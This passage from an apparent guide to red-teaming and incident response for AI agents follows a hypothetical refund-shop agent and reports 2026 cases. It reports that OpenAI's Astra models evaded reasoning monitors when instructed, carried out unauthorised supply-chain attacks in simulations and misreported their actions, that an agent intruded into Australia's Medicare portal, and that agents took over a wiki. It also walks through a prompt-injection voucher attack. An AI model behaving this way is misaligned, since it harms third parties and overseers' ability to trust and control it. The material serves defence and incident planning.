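OpenAI faced a much larger version of the shop's decision in 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, classes a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on such targets from a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 7 August it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

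On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, and two days later it began a staged release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and programmers were to follow within days. OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

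Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 more recent ones, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI interpreted these mixed results cautiously and treated the model as Critical.

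The evidence about safeguards is harder to judge. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI relies on filters and monitoring to deal with the rest. On Gray Swan's benchmark, planted instructions succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also hid a tempting but forbidden target near the hardest ExploitGym tasks, and Astra never attacked it. GPT-5.6 Sol did, but three OpenAI pages give different rates (55.4%, 56% and 48%) for what appears to be the same test. This discrepancy hardly affects the comparison with Astra, though it matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the result.

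OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report about the safeguards, and the company's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. Only a summary of that report is public, because the full version could help attackers. Outsiders can therefore see many of the failure rates but not the full argument that those rates are low enough.

OpenAI did publish one important remaining risk in *Safety overview* (2026), which reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to. This weakens a safeguard that the release partly depends on. Outside tests also complicate the claim that Astra keeps to its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports AISI's finding that, in simulations, Astra was more likely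 than the older model to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: no release

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. Mint adds that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. A shop could face the same trade-off if it rewarded its agent for closing as many complaints as possible.

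Far less is public about this decision than about the release of Astra. The press accounts rest on a Wall Street Journal report and Jain's statements, and they contain no failure rates, test descriptions or threshold. Readers can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI set the threshold before it saw the results. The decision is still some evidence that the tests influenced what OpenAI released, because the company gave up a product just before its developer conference. But OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny at the time, which gave it a reason to appear careful. Jain described the standard as particularly high for models released to users, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI stopped using the model internally.

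OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The system card, as quoted by thezvi, describes the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. Without published figures for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't check how much of that fault OpenAI fixed before releasing GPT-6.2.

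## Monitoring and incident response after release

The refund agent goes into use with some weaknesses unfixed. The finance director has accepted the risk that an employee approves a false claim, and the mail search still returns messages from strangers. The red-teamer knows what these failures look like in the logs, so the shop should use her knowledge to set up alarms before she leaves.

OWASP lists integration with defensive operations among the aims of its red-teaming manual. For the shop, this means that every finding it has accepted or only partly fixed needs a signal to log, a rule for raising an alert, an owner and a response. The handover might look like this (all entries invented):

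| Finding | State at release | Signal | Alert rule | Owner | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email diverts a refund | The refund tool checks the account; the search still returns strangers' mail | Refunds the tool rejects | The rejected account number came from someone other than the customer | Head of payments | Isolate the message and find every session that read it |
| The agent reveals an address | The order lookup returns none; old emails may contain one | Postal addresses in replies | The recipient is not the customer on the order | Data protection lead | Hold the reply and switch off the mail search |
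| An employee approves a false claim above €100 | Accepted until 1 March, with a daily cap of €2,000 | Time spent on each approval; daily total | Under 15 seconds, or over €1,000 in a day | Head of fraud | A second employee checks that day's approvals |
| A dishonest customer gets a small refund | Some known tricks still work | Refunds per payment account | Third refund to one account in 30 days | Head of fraud | Pass the customer's next claims to an employee |
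| The agent writes an insulting poem | Instructions and a filter | Replies the filter blocks | More than five in a day | Head of customer service | Read them and look for a common cause |

The better alert rule checks where the account number came from, so the agent's log has to record that. Raising an alert whenever the tool rejects a refund would be a simpler first rule, but most of those alerts would be false, because in the retest 4 of 100 honest customers wanted their money in a different account.

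Each owner also needs permission to carry out the first response without asking anyone. Otherwise an alert on Saturday night may have no effect until Monday.

### What to log and how long to keep it

The payment system's own records would show a diverted refund as an ordinary payment by an authorised account. To reconstruct what the agent did, the shop has to log:

- the time, the session, and the versions of the model, system prompt, tools and filters
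- every text the agent read, with its sender, including whatever the mail search returned
- every tool call, with its details, the credentials it used and its result, including rejected calls
- each filter's decision and score
- the agent's written reasoning, if the supplier provides it
- the reply the customer received
- every human approval, with the name, the time and what the employee saw on screen

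A good way to check the log is to pick one wrongful refund from a test and ask an employee to identify, using only the log, which message caused it.

A log this complete is also a second copy of the customers' private correspondence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows the shop to keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs it. The shop could keep two logs. One would hold the full text for 30 days, and only two named people could open it. The other would hold the actions for a year, with message numbers in place of the messages. Both periods are illustrative. When somebody declares an incident, the shop stops deleting the records related to it. The shop should also tell employees that it times their approvals, because this is a form of workplace monitoring.

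### Why most alerts are false

Some attacks never trigger a rejected refund, so the shop might add a detector that reads whole sessions and flags suspicious ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that the detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of normal sessions. If a large retailer runs it on a million sessions, 100 of which are attacks, it flags 95 attacks and about 5,000 normal sessions, so only one alert in 54 is real. At five minutes per alert, employees would spend about 425 hours finding 95 attacks, and they would probably stop reading carefully long before the end.

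Most alerts are false because the *base rate*, the share of sessions that are attacks, is low. Catching more attacks hardly helps, because a detector that missed none would still produce 5,000 false alerts and only 100 true ones. Halving the false-alarm rate would remove 2,500 false alerts. The refund shop would have fewer alerts to review because it is small. With 20,000 sessions a month and the same base rate, it would get two attacks and about 100 false alerts, which would take roughly a day to read.

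The retailer has several ways to improve the ratio:

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Stricter threshold, which catches 80% of attacks and flags 0.05% of normal sessions | 80 | 500 | 14% |
| Second check of each alert, which keeps 85% of the true ones and 3% of the false ones | 81 | 150 | 35% |
| Detector runs only on the 20,000 sessions where the agent paid after reading a stranger's mail, which include 90 of the attacks | 86 | 100 | 46% |

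Each change causes the system to miss some attacks that the original detector would have caught. The second check works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both checks tend to mistake angry customers for attackers, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors.

The retailer could instead avoid human review of refund alerts by holding each flagged refund for a day while the system asks the customer to confirm it through the website. Staff would not have to read 5,000 transcripts, though 5,000 customers in a million would wait a little longer. A delay would not help with a possible address leak, because the reply has already gone out. For leaks, the retailer should accept more false alerts and pay people to read them.

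### Testing the alarms with recorded attacks

To find out how many attacks it misses, the retailer needs sessions that it already knows contain attacks. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions won't work, because there are only five attacks among almost 995,000 of them, and a sample of 1,000 has about a 0.5% chance of including even one.

The refund shop already has attacks that its red-teamer recorded. It can replay them in the staged copy, with the logs feeding the same alert rules as in production, and follow each attack through to the response. Suppose, with invented figures, that it replays 40 attacks. The log records 39 correctly, the rules raise an alert for 33, the owner sees 30 of those alerts within 15 minutes, and 24 lead to the right response. The rules caught 83% of the attacks, but the monitoring as a whole handled only 60%. The shop can use the separate counts to tell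 whether it needs to fix a log field, a rule, a phone number or a set of instructions.

The shop should include new variants of the attacks, as it does when it retests a repair. It should also replay some attacks on an old, unrepaired version of the agent. Many attacks on the repaired version end in a rejected refund, so those replays can't show whether the shop notices a successful attack.

Alarms can also stop working without anybody noticing, for example when a developer renames a field in the log. To check for this, the shop could ask the live refund tool once a week to send the refund for a test order to the wrong account. The tool should reject the request, and the head of payments should get an alert.

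### An incident, step by step

NIST's current guide to incident response is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Its 2012 predecessor described response as a cycle of separate activities by a separate team, when most incidents were over within a day or two. According to the current guide, recovery now often takes weeks or months, and response is part of everyday risk management. An organisation prepares by governing, identifying and protecting against its risks. When an incident occurs, it detects it, responds and recovers, and it passes on lessons as soon as it learns them.

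Nelson and colleagues leave out detailed technical instructions because these change too often and differ too much between organisations. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) supplies some for AI systems. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project under the standards body OASIS. The framework follows the NIST life cycle and adds measures such as switching back to an earlier model.

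A hypothetical incident at the refund shop begins four months after release, when the shop gives its agent a tool that emails €50 vouchers to unhappy customers. Nobody asks the red-teamer to test the tool, because a voucher doesn't seem like money. At 9:10 on a Tuesday, an alert shows that five vouchers have gone to one email address within an hour.

The head of fraud first has to decide whether this is an incident. Nelson and colleagues define an event as anything observable, and an incident as something that endangers information or a system without lawful authority, or that breaks security rules. Five vouchers to one address could be legitimate, for example if a large family had bad luck. She opens two of the sessions, finds the same stranger's message in both, and declares an incident at 9:25.

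It's less clear what counts as an AI incident. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) found no widely accepted definition. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes that passage in its own advice, and includes cases in which somebody attacks the AI, somebody misuses it or its data, or it breaks. In *Expect the unexpected*, a talk about practice at Google, Kumakaw separates cyber incidents, which threaten a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic. These distinctions help later, when the shop sorts its records. At 9:10 nobody knows whether the vouchers result from an attack or a mistake, so the same people should receive reports of both.

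Next the shop has to contain the damage:

| Action | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the voucher tool | New vouchers | Vouchers waiting in the queue |
| Revoke the agent's credentials for the voucher service | Queued vouchers as well | The planted message, which the agent can still read |
| Isolate the planted message | This attack | Copies with other wording |
| Roll back to the version without the voucher tool | Everything released with the tool | The planted message; also, faults that the shop has repaired since |
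| Send all mail to employees | Everything the agent does | A growing pile of unanswered mail |

The shop disables the tool at 9:27, revokes the credentials at 9:35, and then cancels the unspent vouchers. It copies the mailbox and the logs before moving the planted message, since the investigators will need them in their original state. Rolling back the agent would achieve little, because the attack is in the mailbox and an older version would read the same message.

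In CoSAI's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers do it, and lawyers give advice first. The shop should get that advice before any incident, as a written rule that the head of fraud may disable any tool on her own. Disabling the voucher tool for an hour by mistake does far less harm than waiting for a lawyer.

### Investigating something that won't repeat exactly

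In this case, the agent issued all the vouchers with its own valid credentials, for a purpose the shop had approved. The stranger never logged in, so investigators can't rely on the usual signs of a break-in, such as an unfamiliar login or program. The useful evidence is what the agent read before it issued each voucher. In the log, 31 sessions retrieved the planted message, and 11 of those sent the stranger a voucher, for a total of €550.

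The agent read the same message in the other 20 sessions and nothing happened. One rerun would prove little, so an engineer uses the red-teamer's method and runs the same customer's request 20 times with the planted message and 20 times without it. The stranger gets a voucher in 8 of the runs with the message and in none of the runs without it. This is good evidence that the message caused the vouchers, though it can't explain why the agent failed in one particular session and not in the next. The engineer also shouldn't rely on the agent's own explanation of why it sent a voucher, because the agent will produce a plausible answer that is new text rather than a record of what happened.

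Rerunning a session works only if the shop can still use the same model. If the supplier has replaced it, failing to reproduce the problem proves nothing about the old version. The supplier may also have other useful evidence. Nelson and colleagues note that a provider can compare events across its customers and may notice an attack before any one of them does. They want contracts to define who does what in an incident, including who has authority to act and what the provider may share with its other customers. The shop should agree on these terms before an incident occurs.

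An AI assistant that summarises the logs for the investigators will also read the planted message, so the assistant should have no tools and no access to anything but the logs.

The vouchers contained the names of their intended recipients, so a stranger has received personal data. Under the GDPR, the shop must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The shop may provide the information in stages. If the risk to the customers is high, the shop must also tell them without undue delay.

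To recover, developers change the voucher tool to send vouchers only to the address on the customer's account. CoSAI recommends validating a system's performance, safety and compliance before putting it back into service. The shop runs its benchmark and regression suite, gives the red-teamer a day to test the changed tool, and then switches the tool on for 5% of mail. The shop also sends new vouchers to the customers who never received theirs.

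CoSAI also recommends a review that blames nobody and ends with tasks, each with an owner and a deadline. The developers made a coding mistake in the voucher tool, but the reviewers should also ask why a new tool went live without a new test. This happened because the shop's rule used the word "payments". One task is to change that word to "anything of value", which the shop can do the same afternoon.

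### Rehearsals

CoSAI recommends *tabletop exercises*, in which the people responsible talk through an invented incident, and exercises in which one side attacks with prompts while the other defends. A useful tabletop exercise for the shop starts with an awkward situation, such as a customer posting a screenshot of somebody else's address at 18:40 on a Friday while the head of fraud is on a plane. The organiser adds complications during the discussion, such as a journalist's phone call or a supplier who says that everything is normal. Participants often discover within the first ten minutes that only the absent colleague has the password for the tool settings.

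Discussing an incident won't show whether the switches work, so the shop should repeat its earlier stop rehearsal on the live system by disabling the voucher tool for two minutes in a quiet hour. It should also run without the agent for a morning. If the agent normally answers 650 emails a day and the employees can answer 180 (invented figures), the backlog grows by 470 a day, so the shop needs to know which customers it would answer first.

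Someone outside the team should send a report to the organization's security address and time the reply. This test would have helped a government agency in September 2026.

### The Medicare case

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency Services Australia publishes statistics about it on a website. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got past the site's restrictions while researching public spending on medicines. OpenAI was testing an internal model without its usual safeguards, and it found the intrusion later, when it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released in November:

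| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
| 10 September, 2:42 | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public |
| 11 September, 14:12 | Staff see the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, rate its impact as low, and inform Australia's signals intelligence agency |
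| 15 September, 18:00 | Services Australia takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator hear about it |

The longest delay, nearly eight weeks, came before OpenAI knew about the incident. Better monitoring during the test might have shortened it, but a reporting rule could not have. The next four weeks are harder to excuse. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts".

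Checking first can prevent false alarms. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and reporting every suspicious one would send many agencies looking for intrusions that never happened. But in this case the extra time didn't produce an accurate report. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes a later company statement that lists credentials among the things its model retrieved. Meanwhile, a briefing for the responsible minister had repeated the earlier assurance. The portal also still had a flaw that other attackers could have found while OpenAI was checking.

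Services Australia also lost time. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the portal stayed online for another four days after staff read it. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that the agency checked the inbox only once a day and that the inbox attracted hoaxes. OpenAI could have telephoned the agency or gone through the Australian cybersecurity authorities.

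In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the access and the response. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated, and that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

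The refund shop could send or receive such a message. If its agent harms another company, the shop should phone somebody, then write down what it knows, what it doesn't know yet, what the other company should do now and when the next update will come. It should include details the recipient can check, such as exact times and network addresses, so the message doesn't look like a hoax. If a later update corrects an earlier one, its first line should say so, because the earlier version may already have reached a minister.

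If the shop receives the message, it will need its logs. Services Australia checked its own logs about three months after the event to see whether the model had done no more than OpenAI reported. By then the refund shop would have deleted the full text of its sessions and kept only its log of actions, which would show what the agent did but not the wording of the message that made it do so.

### Telling the public

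OpenAI has a separate policy for telling the public about cases, as distinct from telling victims. It published the policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, along with reports on six other cases. The policy lets any employee flag a case. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed deadline.

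Publishing such cases early may reveal flaws that the victims haven't repaired. The Australian officials also didn't want publicity yet, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. But without a deadline, the cases that matter most to outsiders could stay private the longest. A common compromise in software security is to agree on a publication date, often 90 days after the flaw is reported, and publish then even if the repair is late.

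A company also controls what it counts as an incident. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring. The company knew about the takeover but didn't disclose it, on the grounds that it wasn't a security incident. OpenAI acknowledged some other cases only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository.

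### Reporting deadlines

Three sets of rules now give developers of the most capable models fixed deadlines for reporting to governments. The table lists the GDPR because it applies to many ordinary deployers, including the refund shop if it operates in the EU.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, safety and security chapter | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days |
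| Same | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Same | 5 days |
| Same | A death | Same | 10 days |
| Same | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Same | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | State office for AI oversight | 72 hours |
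| GDPR | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours |

Under the EU code, these are deadlines for a first report. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. California requires a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

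All these periods depend on what the company knows, so none would have started in June for the Medicare breach. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August, a five-day deadline on 17 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August. OpenAI's email came after all three, but that doesn't necessarily mean the company broke these rules. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An intrusion that exposed aggregate health statistics probably fits none of them. It might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, though that is debatable and the victim was outside the EU.

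The frontier rules also concern reports to a regulator. A developer could meet every EU, California and New York deadline while the organisation its model broke into remained unaware of the incident. The shop can close part of this gap with contracts that require its model supplier and hired testers to call a specified telephone number within 24 hours of suspecting that an incident affects its data.

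### Turning reports into tests

After release, thousands of customers use the refund agent in ways the testers never tried. The shop hears about failures from complaints, its own employees, researchers and other companies' disclosures. Whatever the source, somebody tries to reproduce the failure and writes a finding record, as the red-teamer did.

After the voucher incident, the regression suite gets a test in which the voucher tool must refuse a request to write to a stranger's address. The benchmark gets ten new items with planted messages about vouchers, in wording the developers haven't seen. The monitoring gets a rule for rejected vouchers, and the threat model gets a new row. Before any real email becomes a test item, an employee replaces the names, addresses and order numbers with invented ones.

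Complaints are a good source of tests for false refusals. A customer whose honest claim the agent turned down is likely to say so, and the shop can add her email to its test set of honest requests that look suspicious. Complaints are much less useful for finding attacks that customers can't see. None of the customers in the voucher incident complained, because they hadn't been expecting vouchers. Tests built only from complaints would help the shop avoid rudeness but wouldn't help it stop theft.

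The usual rules of a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report, need some changes for an AI agent. The shop should ask how many attempts were made and how many succeeded, and repeat the attack itself before deciding whether to pay. It should pay for each new underlying cause rather than each successful attack. It should also give researchers two invented customers in the staged copy, so they can show that one can obtain the other's address without accessing a real person's data. Researchers who stay within these limits get a safe harbour from legal action.

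A small company may not be able to afford rewards, but it can publish a security contact, have someone read the messages every working day, and tell each reporter what happened to their report. A researcher who hears nothing for a month may decide to publish the flaw.

### When to call the red team back

A planned change to the model, a tool or a permission already calls for new attacks. Events after release can call for them as well:

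| Event | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| An incident uses a route missing from the threat model | Run a fresh exercise that starts again from the inventory |
| A tool's limit blocks an attack nobody had recorded | Give a red-teamer a day or two on that route, since the next attempt may aim at something the limit doesn't cover |
| A repaired weakness returns | Find out how the repair disappeared, then test fresh variants |
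| The supplier or a similar company discloses a new kind of attack | Try it in the staged copy within a week, and run a full exercise if it works |
| The agent starts serving customers in another language | Hire testers who write that language |
| A year passes without an exercise | Run one anyway |

The second event, a blocked attack, shows that somebody is trying to attack the shop's system, and the shop only has to spend time reading the log to learn this. It is also the easiest event to ignore, because nothing went wrong.

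The shop had kept six of its 20 red-teaming days for surprises. If the voucher incident takes three of them, the other three have to last until the next budget. The finance director should know this before agreeing to give the agent another tool.
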